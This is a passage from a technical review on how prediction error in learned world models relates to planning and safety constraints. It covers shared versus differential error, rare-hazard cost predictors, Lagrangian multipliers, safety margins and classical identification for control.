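Calculating decision-relevant error requires knowing which variables matter. In the grid world, a yes-or-no list of relevant variables worked as well as graded weights. So did the squared error in predicted value, which value-aware losses build on, but calculating it requires the exact optimal value function. When Wang, Fan and Huang estimated the weights from exploratory data, about 40% of the weight fell on irrelevant variables, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error. Including one irrelevant signal by mistake weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant variables did no harm, but only because the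 noise was spread evenly over all six. In a learned model, the omitted variable may be the one with the large error, and for a safety constraint, omitting a relevant variable is more dangerous than including an irrelevant one.

### Errors that all candidate actions share

A planner chooses by comparing actions from the same starting state, so an error that shifts all the predictions together may not change its choice. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separated this shared error from errors in the differences between actions. They restored a simulator to one exact state and ran $K$ candidate action sequences from it. With $p_j$ for the predicted outcome of sequence $j$, $z_j$ for the real outcome, and bars for averages over the $K$ sequences, the mean squared error splits exactly in two:

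$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert p_j - z_j\rVert^2 = \underbrace{\lVert \bar p-\bar z\rVert^2}_{\text{shared error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \big\lVert (p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\big\rVert^2}_{\text{error in the differences}}.$$

The braking car example shows how each part of the error affects the ranking of braking sequences. Three sequences would really stop the car at −1, 1 and 3 metres from the wall, where −1 means the car needed another metre and crashed. One model predicts 1, 3 and 5. Its mean squared error is 4, all of it shared, and it ranks the sequences correctly. A second model predicts 1.2, 1 and 0.8. It has no shared error and a lower mean squared error of 3.2, but it reverses the order.

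Min and colleagues tested four families of latent models on four tasks: pushing a block into place, moving between two rooms, positioning a robot arm and moving a cube. Each task had 256 starting states, with 300 candidate action sequences for each state. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model family and task, the error shared across candidates was larger than the differences in error between them. The researchers then corrected each part separately with an oracle that used the real outcomes, which a working controller would not have. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the differences gave a better ranking of the candidates and a better top 30 than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. For one model of the robot arm, the rank correlation with the real outcomes was 0.24 higher when they corrected the differences than when they corrected the shared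 error.

The other ten combinations were inconclusive on at least one of the comparisons, but correcting the shared error did not clearly lead to better decisions in any of them. In a separate test on a fifth model, LeWorldModel, correcting the shared error did work better on the block and the robot arm. That test used a different model and different candidates, and it executed the average of the selected action sequences. Min and colleagues could not say which change mattered. The relative size of the two parts of the error also depends on the candidates. When Min and colleagues compared four more varied sequences instead of 300 from the end of a planner's search, the part that differed between candidates made up most of the error in 15 of 16 cases.

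None of these tasks had a safety limit, and adding one can change which model works better. In the car example, a planner that parks as close as possible without touching the wall would pick the first sequence under the first model, which predicts that the car stops a metre short, but the car would crash. Under the second model, the planner would pick the third sequence, and the car would stop three metres from the wall, losing some reward but avoiding a crash. Without a limit, ranking the actions correctly is enough to find the best one. A constraint, however, compares each prediction with a fixed threshold, and an error shared by all the predictions can move them all across it.

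Min and colleagues also explained why ordinary training can get the differences wrong. Let $g$ be the size of the predicted differences relative to the real ones, and $c$ the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. The error in the differences, relative to the size of the real ones, is

$$1 + g^2 - 2gc.$$

For a positive $c$, this is smallest at $g = c$. A model that cannot reliably predict which way an action will push the outcome can therefore lower its loss by predicting that the action hardly matters. This happened with further training on squared error in the block-pushing task, where $g$ fell from 0.71 to 0.25 on predictions 20 model steps ahead. A car model with the same fault would understate the difference between braking and coasting.

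Min and colleagues then tried to reduce the error in the differences through training. They tested six training objectives on four tasks with three random seeds, for a total of 72 runs, and some objectives reduced this error. They then tested three of the six in a real planning loop, where none showed a statistically clear gain over ordinary squared-error training. In the robot-arm task, one objective cut the error in the differences by 8.4%, while success changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to +3.5 that is compatible with either a useful improvement or a loss. On the block task, the further squared-error training itself clearly lowered success, by 6.6 percentage points from the original model.

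### States that only the planner visits

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) argues that validation error is only weakly linked to control performance because most action sequences a planner tries lead to states unlike any in the recordings. Error averaged over the recordings is therefore a poor guide to how the model behaves in those states. In experiments with latent models and model predictive control, success across training seeds was essentially uncorrelated with one-step validation error, but it did track a score that measured accuracy on the states the planner could reach.

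This fits Lambert and colleagues' observation that error on the planner's trajectories rose before the reward fell. It is less clear how an engineer would obtain such a score for a safety constraint, because it requires the real outcomes of actions that the planner considers and rejects. For the car, these include coasting toward the wall at full speed. An engineer can test such actions safely in a simulator, but the most informative tests on a real road are too dangerous to run.

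A model can mispredict the effects of other actions, even in familiar states, if its training recordings show only one action in those states. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* separates observational prediction, of what usually happens next, from interventional prediction, of what would happen if the controller took a given action. If every recorded driver brakes near the wall, a model can predict correctly that cars stop there without learning that the brakes stop them. When a planner evaluates coasting, the model may then wrongly predict that the car will stop. Recorded data are sufficient for interventional prediction only if they include enough different actions and nothing hidden influenced both the action and the outcome. Training on videos of people is harder still because the videos don't record the actions, so another model has to infer them.

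### How much a perfect model would help

If prediction error were the main obstacle to good control, a perfect model should bring a large improvement. Palenicek and colleagues tested this in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by replacing the learned model with the simulator's own dynamics. They studied value expansion, in which a model predicts rewards for a few steps and a learned value function estimates the rest:

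$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V(s_H).$$

Longer horizons $H$ let the agent learn from less data, but each extra step helped less than the one before. At the same horizon, the agent learned only marginally better with the perfect model than with a learned one. Model-free versions of the method, which take the extra steps from recorded experience, performed about as well. A later study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024), also concluded that model accuracy helps but is not the main bottleneck.

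These results also limit how much a better training loss could have helped in the same setting. A perfect model satisfies every criterion in this field, including likelihood, correct Bellman updates and low decision-relevant error. If a perfect model brings only a marginal gain, a loss that distributes the errors better can hardly bring more. This limit applies to value expansion on standard control tasks, where a learned value function estimates much of the return. Model errors can do more harm to a planner that relies on the model for its whole horizon. Palenicek and colleagues also measured how quickly reward rose and did not count constraint violations, so a perfect model might still prevent many crashes while adding little reward.

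Min and colleagues found that prediction error limited planning in latent models on some tasks but not on others. They replaced each predicted outcome with the model's own encoding of the real one, as if prediction had been perfect, and checked how well the planner's score then ranked the candidates. For LeWorldModel, the rank correlation with the real outcomes rose from 0.46 to 0.98 on the robot arm and from 0.19 to 0.63 on the block, so prediction was a serious bottleneck on both tasks. On the cube task, the score stayed close to useless in all five model families because distance to the goal in the compressed state did not reflect the cube's distance from its target, which better prediction cannot fix.

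A latent model can achieve low prediction error by discarding information. When Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWorldModel's training that keeps its compressed states spread out, the states collapsed. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but success also fell on every task.

One-step prediction also has theoretical support. Wei and colleagues note that, from a Bayesian point of view, learning from one-step transitions retains all the information needed for both the model and the policy. But the best policy would have to account for every plausible set of model parameters, which generally takes too much computation. Practical systems instead plan with one or a few fitted models, whose one-step errors compound when the planner runs them forward.

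### Choosing evidence for a safety claim

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* surveys what researchers measure when they present a new world model and sorts the measurements into eight levels, from whether generated video looks plausible at the lowest to whether a policy improves by training in the model at the highest. Many benchmarks give most of their weight to the quality of the generated video or text, and some papers then claim more about decisions than such scores can support. The position paper asks researchers to specify which policies and outcomes a model meant for decisions has to get right, though it accepts judging a video generator by its videos. It lists constraints among the outcomes that may matter more than pixels. A few of the surveyed works look at safety. One benchmark counts infractions in simulated driving, and a study of a video simulator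 for robot policies reports qualitative findings from safety tests.

An engineer can use a correlation across models to judge whether validation error is a sensible way to choose among models like those in the pool, but it provides little evidence about a different pool. Changing the range of irrelevant noise would have changed the correlation in the grid world, and mixing early and late models may have strengthened it on the cart and pole.

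Interventions give stronger evidence of causation. When Lambert and colleagues altered the last layer and Wang, Fan and Huang moved the noise, only the model changed, so it must have caused the change in reward. But both groups chose errors to illustrate a point, and errors from ordinary training may be milder or occur elsewhere.

Oracle repairs can show which part of a system is worth improving and roughly how much improving it could help. Min and colleagues' repairs improved the ranking of candidates, but their 72 training runs produced no clear gain in a planning loop. This may be because the repairs rely on information that a real controller lacks. An engineer could use the same method for safety by replacing only the predicted costs with real ones and counting how many violations disappear.

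Almost all of these experiments measured reward, task success or distance from a goal. The sample sizes that suit those measures are too small to test whether a controller meets a strict safety limit. Lambert and colleagues gave each model ten trials. A controller that crashes in 1% of runs would complete ten trials without a crash about 90% of the time. It takes roughly 3,000 runs without a crash to conclude with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below the car's limit of one in a thousand. At that standard, the cart-and-pole comparison of 1,000 models would need about 3 million trials instead of 10,000.

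## Rare hazards and models of constraint cost

Crashes too rare to count in a short test are just as rare in training data. A planner with a crash limit needs a cost predictor, a function $\hat c(s,a)$ that estimates the constraint cost of each imagined step. Suppose an engineer trains one on 10,000 transitions, of which 100 are unsafe. A predictor that always outputs "safe" is 99% accurate, but its recall, the share of unsafe transitions it flags, is zero. A second predictor flags 90 of the 100 and raises 300 false alarms. Its accuracy is only 96.9%, but it would let a planner avoid most of the crashes.

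The imbalance is far greater for the braking car. If an approach to the wall lasts 50 steps and the car crashes in one approach in a thousand, only one transition in 50,000 is unsafe. A model that always predicts "safe" is then 99.998% accurate, and its accuracy rises as the policy improves.

The training loss can favour the same useless answer. When the inputs do not separate safe transitions from unsafe ones, squared error is lowest for a constant prediction equal to the average cost, and absolute error is lowest for a constant zero. Either way every action looks equally dangerous, so the planner has no reason to brake. (The network that missed the key pickup in the grid world failed in much the same way.)

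High recall on recorded data can overstate how well a constraint model prevents unsafe plans, because the planner selects for the model's mistakes. Suppose the planner compares 1,000 braking sequences. Half of them would crash, and those earn more reward because they brake later. A model with 90% recall misses 50 of the 500 crashing sequences. The planner then picks one of those 50, because they earn more reward than any safe sequence.

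### Three faults behind one crash

Wang and colleagues distinguish a hazard that the designer left out of the reward, cost and constraints from a hazard whose predicted cost is too low. A low prediction can in turn come from the dynamics model or from the cost predictor, so the same crash can have three explanations:

- **Wrong dynamics.** The model overestimates the brakes and predicts that the car stops a metre short. The cost predictor correctly gives that imagined state a cost of zero.
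- **A blind cost predictor.** The model correctly predicts contact with the wall, but the cost predictor has never met an example of contact and outputs zero.
- **A missing specification.** The car stops in time, but so abruptly that the car behind runs into it. The cost function only counts contact with the wall, so both learned models can be perfect.

An engineer with a recording of the accident can often tell whether the dynamics model, the cost predictor or the cost specification was at fault by giving the predictor the real states instead of the imagined ones. If the predictor then flags the crash, the dynamics model was wrong. If it still outputs zero while the recorded cost is 1, the predictor is wrong. If the recorded cost is also zero, the specification is wrong, and someone has to notice the damage by other means because no score computed from that cost could reveal it.

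Wang and colleagues trace a failure to the earliest thing that went wrong, which may come before any of these. For example, if the recordings never included late braking, they would attribute the crash to missing data, even though the problem first showed up as a wrong prediction. They also accept that it is often impossible to identify the original cause from a collision alone.

### A rising price with nothing to act on

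Real violations raise the Lagrange multiplier, which should push the policy back toward safety. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) give a one-step example, with two actions and a cost budget of zero, in which this correction fails completely.

| Action | Reward | Real cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

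The policy maximizes predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times predicted cost. This objective is 0 for the safe action and 1 for the unsafe one for any $\lambda$, so the policy takes the unsafe action. The real cost of 1 exceeds the budget, so $\lambda$ rises by one step. With a step size of 0.1, $\lambda$ reaches 100 after 1,000 violations, and the policy still takes the unsafe action.

If the predicted cost of the unsafe action were correct, its score would be $1-\lambda$, and the policy would switch once $\lambda$ passed 1. If the predicted cost were 0.1, the policy would switch once $\lambda$ passed 10. A multiplier that responds to real cost can therefore compensate for predictions that are too low by a constant factor, but not for predictions of zero.

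The example keeps the cost predictor fixed, which makes the trap look more permanent than it would be for many learners. An agent that continued to collect data would record a violation at every step, and in a problem this small its predictor would soon learn from them. The trap lasts when the agent learns only from previously recorded data, when the few violations barely change the predictor, or when the predictor's inputs do not show the hazard.

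Shmueli and Shperberg's system, CA-MAMBA, trains teams of agents inside a world model and sets a single multiplier from the cost of real episodes. They compared this with a multiplier based on imagined cost, which SafeDreamer uses when it trains a policy in imagination. On a simulated running robot with a cost limit of 25 for speeding, the average final cost was 87.0 with the multiplier based on imagined cost and 16.6 with the one based on real cost. Each figure averages only three runs, and the 87.0 figure has a standard deviation of 75.

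Their StarCraft experiments suggest that the cost predictions there did point toward lower-cost behavior. In a battle of eight soldiers against eight, each soldier lost adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is zero. The average cost was 5.28 with the multiplier fixed at zero. It fell to 2.05 with the multiplier based on real cost, and to 1.75 with a multiplier fixed at 1, which also had a slightly higher win rate. No version met the limit. At a multiplier of 5, the agents avoided combat and won no battles, which did not count as safe either because the cost function also penalizes survivors when enemies remain at the end.

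### How large a safety margin has to be

A designer could instead require the imagined cost to stay below the limit by more than the model can be wrong. Shmueli and Shperberg derive such a margin for a policy that runs for $H$ steps:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\big(\epsilon_c + t\,\epsilon_P\,c_{\max}\big).$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ bounds the average gap between real and predicted cost at any step, and $c_{\max}$ is the width of the range of possible one-step costs. The transition error $\epsilon_P$ is an average total variation distance, where total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system assign to the same event. If the imagined cost is at most $b-\Delta$, the real cost over those $H$ steps is at most $b$.

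Both averages run over the states and actions that the real system visits under the policy in question. The factor $t$ multiplies the transition error because a wrong next state can change the cost of every step after it. At Shmueli and Shperberg's settings, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 14$, the margin is

$$\Delta = 13.1\,\epsilon_c + 83.2\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P.$$

Recall enters through $\epsilon_c$. Suppose costs and predictions are all 0 or 1. Let $q$ be the share of visited transitions that are unsafe, $R$ the recall on them, and $F$ the share of safe transitions that raise a false alarm. The average gap between real and predicted cost is

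$$q(1-R) - (1-q)F.$$

Without false alarms, the gap is the cost that the predictor misses. When 1% of visited transitions are unsafe, a predictor with zero recall adds 0.131 to the margin, and one with 90% recall adds 0.013. In the two-action example, the policy takes the unsafe action every time, so $q=1$, $R=0$ and the one-step margin is 1. The imagined cost of zero therefore correctly fails to certify any budget smaller than 1.

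The same formula shows why old recordings can mislead. If an earlier policy took the unsafe action once in a thousand steps, the gap estimated from its data would be 0.001. If an update then makes the policy take that action every time, the gap becomes 1. To calculate the margin, the engineer needs the recall on states that the new policy will visit, but doesn't have those states yet.

A predictor can also have a small average gap and poor recall. If 1% of transitions are unsafe, a predictor that flags a random 1% gets the average cost exactly right because its false alarms cancel its misses. However, it identifies almost none of the hazards and doesn't help the policy learn which transitions to avoid.

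In practice, transition error makes the margin useless before cost-prediction error does. On three robot tasks, Shmueli and Shperberg estimated the cost predictor's average bias at no more than 0.004 per step, which adds about 0.05 to the margin. That would be tolerable, since the limit of 25 is equivalent to about 0.33 over the same 14 steps. But any transition error above 0.16 makes the margin larger than the biggest gap a model could produce, and their estimates for individual agents ranged from 0.45 to 0.77. These estimates are upper bounds that stay above zero even for a perfect model, so the true error may be much smaller, but nobody can certify that from the logs.

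They therefore compared imagined and real cost directly. The model's predictions were too low in 17 of 18 runs, and by about a third in the StarCraft battle. The error in that battle probably came from the dynamics model, because the next states it predicted were consistently less costly than the real ones. The cost predictor's average bias there was under 1% of the real cost, too small to explain the error. But the team in that battle lost about one soldier every 12 steps, so the hazard was not rare. Shmueli and Shperberg list recall on cost events among the measurements still to be made.

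### Balancing safe and unsafe data

The oldest remedy is to change the mixture of training data. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) stored safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers and capped the ratio of safe to unsafe examples used in training. They also replaced the usual neural network with LightGBM, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees (here, 400), because it handles imbalanced classes better and takes little compute to train.

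The planner then rolled each candidate sequence through four or five dynamics networks and, at each step, took the highest cost that any of them led to. This offers some protection against wrong dynamics as well, provided at least one network predicts the hazard. (Other methods add a penalty to the predicted cost where the model is uncertain.)

Liu and colleagues tested the system on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazard zones or touching vases. They compared it with two planners that, for each predicted violation, subtracted a large penalty from the reward. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs.

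| Task | Separate cost limit | Penalty, cross-entropy search | Penalty, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, harder | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, easier | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, harder | 96 | 578 | 509 |

All three planners used the same classifier and dynamics networks, so these large differences reflect only how the planner handles predicted costs and provide little evidence about the two buffers. Liu and colleagues did not test the classifier without rebalancing and did not report its recall.

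Rebalancing also distorts the predicted probabilities. If unsafe transitions make up 1% of the data and the engineer trains on equal numbers of each kind, the classifier's odds of "unsafe" are 99 times too high. A state with a true risk of 1% gets a predicted risk of 50%. Liu and colleagues used their classifier in a planner that rejects anything risky, where this distortion matters little. A planner with a budget for expected cost would have to divide the odds by 99, or it would brake far too early.

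The method's main limitation is that it needs examples of unsafe transitions, which rebalancing cannot create. Liu and colleagues' robots began with about 5,000 random steps and violated the constraints as they learned. For real machines, Liu and colleagues suggest using historical accident records or training in a simulator first. Having few unsafe examples also limits what a test can establish. If a predictor flags all ten unsafe transitions in a test set, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its recall is above 74%.

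### Making unsafe data from a model and a written rule

Recordings from expensive machines often contain no violations because an operator steps in first. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, point out that such data can still contain states from which a violation is unavoidable. The car is in such a state when it is 24 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, though the recorded cost there is zero. A learner that treats every recorded state as safe will not avoid it.

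Their method, PROCO, generates the missing examples in five steps:

1. Train several dynamics networks on the safe recordings, using ordinary squared error.
2. Give a language model a description of the state variables and of the constraint, and ask it to write a cost function that is stricter than the constraint requires.
3. Check that function on a small set of real unsafe transitions, all of which it has to flag, and then on the safe data, where it should flag only a moderate share. If it fails, report the errors to the language model and ask again.
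4. Start from recorded states, run the current policy with some added noise through the dynamics networks, and keep only the imagined trajectories that the cost function flags.
5. Use the flagged trajectories and the relabelled recordings to learn which states are already doomed.

For the last step, let $h(s)$ be positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere. On imagined data, the learner updates its estimate $Q$ toward

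$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\; \max_{s'}\min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

This value measures the worst future moment, whereas an ordinary cost value sums future costs. The inner minimum represents a controller that chooses the safest available action, and the maximum over $s'$ selects the worst next state predicted by any of the dynamics networks. A positive value means that even the safest action fails to prevent a violation.

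The stricter cost function shortens the predictions. A car that brakes fully from 24 metres touches the wall after 20 steps, and errors in the dynamics model can build up over all of those steps. If the written rule counts anything within 5 metres of the wall as unsafe, the simulated car reaches that zone after 13 steps. The drawback is that the rule also forbids parking 1 metre from the wall, which the designer wanted the car to be able to do.

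Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms for learning from recordings and tested them on 17 simulated tasks, after removing every violation from the training data. In the table, each pair of figures gives the result without PROCO, then with it. Costs and rewards are normalized averages over the tasks.

| Base algorithm | Tasks counted as safe | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
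| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

Cost and reward both fall substantially for all three, although part of the original reward came from ignoring the constraint. Xue and colleagues also used a looser standard for "safe" than the formal goal of zero cost, counting a task as safe if its normalized cost was at most 1.

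They then removed parts of the method one at a time. Safety dropped markedly without the dynamics model, and was also poor when they didn't ask for a stricter rule or didn't check the rule against data. The choice of language model also made a difference. Longer imagined trajectories did no harm on running tasks, where the dynamics were easy to learn, but reduced safety on navigation tasks, where they were harder to learn.

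PROCO therefore requires the constraint to be written in terms of the state variables, which is hard when the state is a list of unlabelled numbers compressed from camera images. Xue and colleagues leave visual tasks to future work. The method can work without unsafe examples in principle, but in their experiments they kept 100 per task to check the cost function, and a project may not have that many. If the function flags all 100, the strongest claim this supports is a recall of at least about 97%, and only if the examples are typical of the violations to come. The evidence is weaker if the same examples are also used to correct the function.

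The dynamics model also has to be accurate near the hazard, where there are the fewest recordings. If the car's recordings contain no ice, the written rule still correctly labels contact with the wall as unsafe, but the model predicts that the car will always stop as if the road were dry. PROCO can fix a cost predictor that fails to recognize a hazard, but it does not correct the dynamics model. It also cannot account for a hazard that the written description leaves out, such as the car behind.

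### Forecasts of other road users

Self-driving cars face the same difficulty when they predict what other people will do. Engineers commonly score a forecast by its average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over $T$ time steps:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t - y_t\rVert.$$

Suppose 99 of 100 nearby cars stay in their lane and one cuts in. A forecaster that assumes every car stays in its lane might be off by 0.3 metres on the 99 and by 3 metres on the one that cuts in, for an average error of 0.33 metres. A second forecaster that is off by 0.5 metres on every car has a worse average, but it predicts the cut-in, so a planner that uses it would brake in time.

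A common variant lets the forecaster output several possible paths and scores only the one closest to what happened. This rewards including the cut-in among the paths, but not giving it a sensible probability. If the forecaster gives the cut-in a probability of one in a thousand when the true chance is one in ten, its score does not change, but a planner that weighs risks by probability may ignore the danger.

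Recorded traffic also can't show how other drivers would respond to the self-driving car. On the road, a forecast influences how the car moves, and other drivers react to that movement. In a recording their behavior is fixed, so if the car edges forward because its forecaster predicts a gap, the recorded driver carries on as before, whereas a real one might brake or speed up. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) identifies this limitation as a major reason why accuracy on fixed datasets can be a poor guide to driving performance, and argues for testing forecasters inside a driving loop. It also finds a trade-off between accuracy and computing time, since a more accurate forecast that arrives late can make for worse driving.

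Some training losses weight forecast errors by their effect on the planner, but a fixed recording still cannot show how other drivers would have reacted. The same caution applies to models that predict the whole scene, such as OccWorld, which predicts which parts of the space around a car will be occupied. OccWorld was evaluated on its planned paths as well as its predictions, but Wang and colleagues note that this evaluation was offline, so it does not establish that a car following those plans would drive safely.

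## Identification for control in classical engineering

Control engineers met the same mismatch in the late 1980s. They call model fitting system identification, and they worked mostly with linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output. *Robust Performance*, a chapter of Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, compares three systems that are small enough to check by hand:

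$$\text{simple: } \frac{100}{s+1} \qquad \text{lagged: } \frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2} \qquad \text{unstable: } \frac{100}{s-1}.$$

Each expression is a transfer function, which gives the ratio of output to input at each frequency. (The letter $s$ here is a frequency variable, not a state.) The simple system obeys $\dot y = -y + 100u$, where $u$ is the input and $y$ is the output. If the input steps from 0 to 1, the output climbs to 100 over a few seconds. The lagged system responds in almost the same way, but is delayed by two lags of 25 milliseconds each. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a software guide that recomputes the example, adds measurement noise and notes that an engineer could then hardly tell which model fits better.

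Suppose a controller applies feedback with a gain of 1, setting $u = r - y$, where $r$ is the target. The simple system becomes $\dot y = -101y + 100r$ and settles within a few hundredths of a second. The lagged system cannot respond that fast, so the controller keeps applying input after it has already applied enough. The output overshoots, the controller overcorrects, and the oscillations grow without limit.

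The unstable system obeys $\dot y = y + 100u$, so without feedback its output grows without bound, unlike that of the simple system. With feedback it becomes $\dot y = -99y + 100r$, which is almost the same as the simple system's equation with feedback.

An ordinary error score gets both comparisons wrong. The largest difference at any frequency is 4.8 between the simple and lagged systems and infinite between the simple and unstable ones. JuliaControl also calculates the Vinnicombe metric, a distance from 0 to 1 that engineers designed for systems under feedback. It is 0.89 for the simple and lagged systems and 0.02 for the simple and unstable ones. (The textbook prints 0.98 instead of 0.89, but both are far above the one third that Vinnicombe recommended as a ceiling.)

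Whether the simple model is good enough depends on the controller. With a feedback gain of 0.2, the lagged system behaves well, and it stays stable up to a gain of about 0.84. According to lecture slides from Linköping University, a model used for feedback control can be bad overall but has to be reliable in certain frequency regions.

### Where a misspecified fit puts its errors

A linear system responds to a sine wave with another sine wave of the same frequency, scaled and shifted in time. The complex number $G_0(\omega)$ records the scaling and shift of the real system at frequency $\omega$, and $G_\theta(\omega)$ does the same for the model. If $v$ is noise, the recorded output is $G_0u + v$, and the one-step prediction error is

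$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{H}\big[(G_0 - G_\theta)\,u + v\big],$$

where the noise model $H$ describes how strong the engineer expects the noise to be at each frequency. Least squares minimizes the average of $\varepsilon^2$, which is maximum likelihood if the noise is Gaussian. When the input does not depend on the noise, the cross terms average out. With $H$ fixed, the remaining noise term is the same for every $\theta$, so with enough data the fit converges to

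$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \big|G_0(\omega) - G_\theta(\omega)\big|^2\, \frac{\Phi_u(\omega)}{|H(\omega)|^2}\, d\omega,$$

where $\Phi_u$ is the power of the input at each frequency. Ljung derived formulas of this kind in the mid-1980s, as Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, recounts.

If the model class contains the real system, the integral can reach zero and the weighting makes no difference with enough data. Otherwise, the model is most accurate at frequencies where the experiment supplied a lot of power and the noise model predicts little noise. This corresponds to two effects described earlier for neural models, where likelihood gives more weight to common recordings and less to transitions with a large predicted variance.

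Suppose the real system is the lagged one and the engineer fits a model without lags. An input of slow steps has nearly all its power at low frequencies, where such a model can fit well. The feedback loop's stability depends on frequencies around 45 radians per second, or seven cycles per second. At those frequencies, the system without lags differs from the lagged one by two and a half times the size of the lagged system's response, but this difference barely affects the fit because the input has so little power there.

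An engineer can shift the model's errors to other frequencies by changing which frequencies excite the system, changing the noise model, or filtering the data with $D$, which multiplies the weight by $|D|^2$. To choose among these options, the engineer needs to know which errors do harm under feedback.

### The error that matters under feedback

Let the controller be $u = K(r-y)$, and ignore noise. The real loop turns the target $r$ into the output $\frac{G_0K}{1+G_0K}\,r$, and the model predicts the same expression with $G$ in place of $G_0$. Subtracting one from the other gives

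$$\frac{G_0K}{1+G_0K} - \frac{GK}{1+GK} = \frac{G_0K(1+GK) - GK(1+G_0K)}{(1+G_0K)(1+GK)} = \frac{(G_0-G)\,K}{(1+G_0K)(1+GK)},$$

because the two terms in $G_0GK^2$ cancel.

At zero frequency, the simple system has a response of 100 and the unstable one of −100, a difference of 200. With $K=1$ the two factors in the denominator are 101 and −99, which shrink the difference to 0.02. Near 45 radians per second, the simple and lagged systems differ by only 2.6. But the lagged system's response there is close to −1, so $1+G_0K$ is about 0.09, and the error grows to about 12. (An unstable loop never settles into a steady response, so the 12 only indicates how strongly feedback amplifies the error.)

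High gain therefore suppresses model errors, and the dangerous ones lie near the crossover frequency, where the gain around the loop passes through 1. The ideal weight on $|G_0-G|^2$ is

$$\left|\frac{K}{(1+G_0K)(1+GK)}\right|^2.$$

The engineer cannot calculate this weight before the experiment because it contains the unknown system $G_0$, the model $G$ they have yet to fit, and the controller $K$ they will design from that model.

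Closed-loop data, recorded while a controller is running, supply part of it. If the controller in the experiment is $K_{\text{id}}$, the target produces the input $\frac{K_{\text{id}}}{1+G_0K_{\text{id}}}\,r$. Substituting the power of that input into the bias formula, with a constant noise model, shows that the fit minimizes

$$\int |G_0-G_\theta|^2 \left|\frac{K_{\text{id}}}{1+G_0K_{\text{id}}}\right|^2 |D|^2\, \Phi_r\, d\omega.$$

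The engineer doesn't need to know $G_0$ to get the factor that contains it, because feedback from the real system shapes the input. If $K_{\text{id}}$ were the final controller, the engineer would only need to choose the filter so that $|D|^2\Phi_r$ matched $1/|1+GK|^2$.

### Identify, redesign, repeat

Since the final controller does not exist yet, engineers approach it in rounds. Several teams arrived at roughly the same procedure in the early 1990s:

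1. Run the real system under the current controller, with some extra excitation in the target signal.
2. Filter the data using the current model and controller, and fit a new model.
3. Design a new controller from that model.
4. Install it and start again.

Schrama gave a justification for alternating in this way, which Gevers, in *Towards a joint design of identification and control*, a survey from 1993, explains. Let $J_{\text{des}}$ be the penalty that the model predicts for a controller, $J_{\text{ach}}$ the penalty on the real system, and $J_{\text{mis}}$ the size of the difference between the two loops, measured in the same units. If the penalty obeys the triangle inequality, then

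$$|J_{\text{des}} - J_{\text{mis}}| \;\le\; J_{\text{ach}} \;\le\; J_{\text{des}} + J_{\text{mis}}.$$

Redesigning the controller with the model held fixed lowers $J_{\text{des}}$, and refitting the model with the controller held fixed lowers $J_{\text{mis}}$. The control objective therefore determines which properties of the system the model must capture accurately.

Zang, Bitmead and Gevers (1995), in *Iterative Weighted Least-squares Identification and Weighted LQG Control Design*, tried this on a simulated fifth-order system, using a third-order model that could not match it. The penalty combined output variance and control effort. Each round used 2,048 samples.

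| Controller | Penalty predicted by its model | Penalty on the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Designed from open-loop data | 1.21 | 11.74 |
| After one round | 1.39 | 9.54 |
| After three rounds | 1.30 | 7.77 |
| After six rounds | 1.20 | 6.86 |
| Designed with full knowledge of the system | – | 6.38 |

Six rounds closed about 90% of the gap to the best controller. But when Zang and colleagues plotted the last model and the open-loop model against the real system, the last model looked much worse. An engineer who selected models by that comparison would have kept the open-loop model, which had the worst controller.

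The rounds improved the choice of controller, but the predicted penalties remained unreliable. After six rounds, the real penalty was still almost six times the prediction, probably in large part because the modeled noise was weaker than the system's actual noise. If the penalty had been a constraint cost with a budget of 5, every model in the table would have predicted that its controller met the budget, although even the controller designed with full knowledge would have exceeded it.

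Zang and colleagues did treat one safety requirement separately, which was stability. If the real system and the model have the same number of unstable modes, a controller that stabilizes the model also stabilizes the real system as long as

$$\left|\frac{(G_0-G)\,K}{1+GK}\right| < 1 \quad\text{at every frequency.}$$

This weights the model error differently from the performance formula because the factor $1+G_0K$ is missing, and if the model is too simple, the two weighted errors cannot always both be small. After each redesign, Zang and colleagues estimated whether the new controller would pass the stability test. If it failed, they kept the old controller and refitted the model with a filter aimed at stability instead of performance. They also made the controller more cautious at frequencies where the data showed a mismatch.

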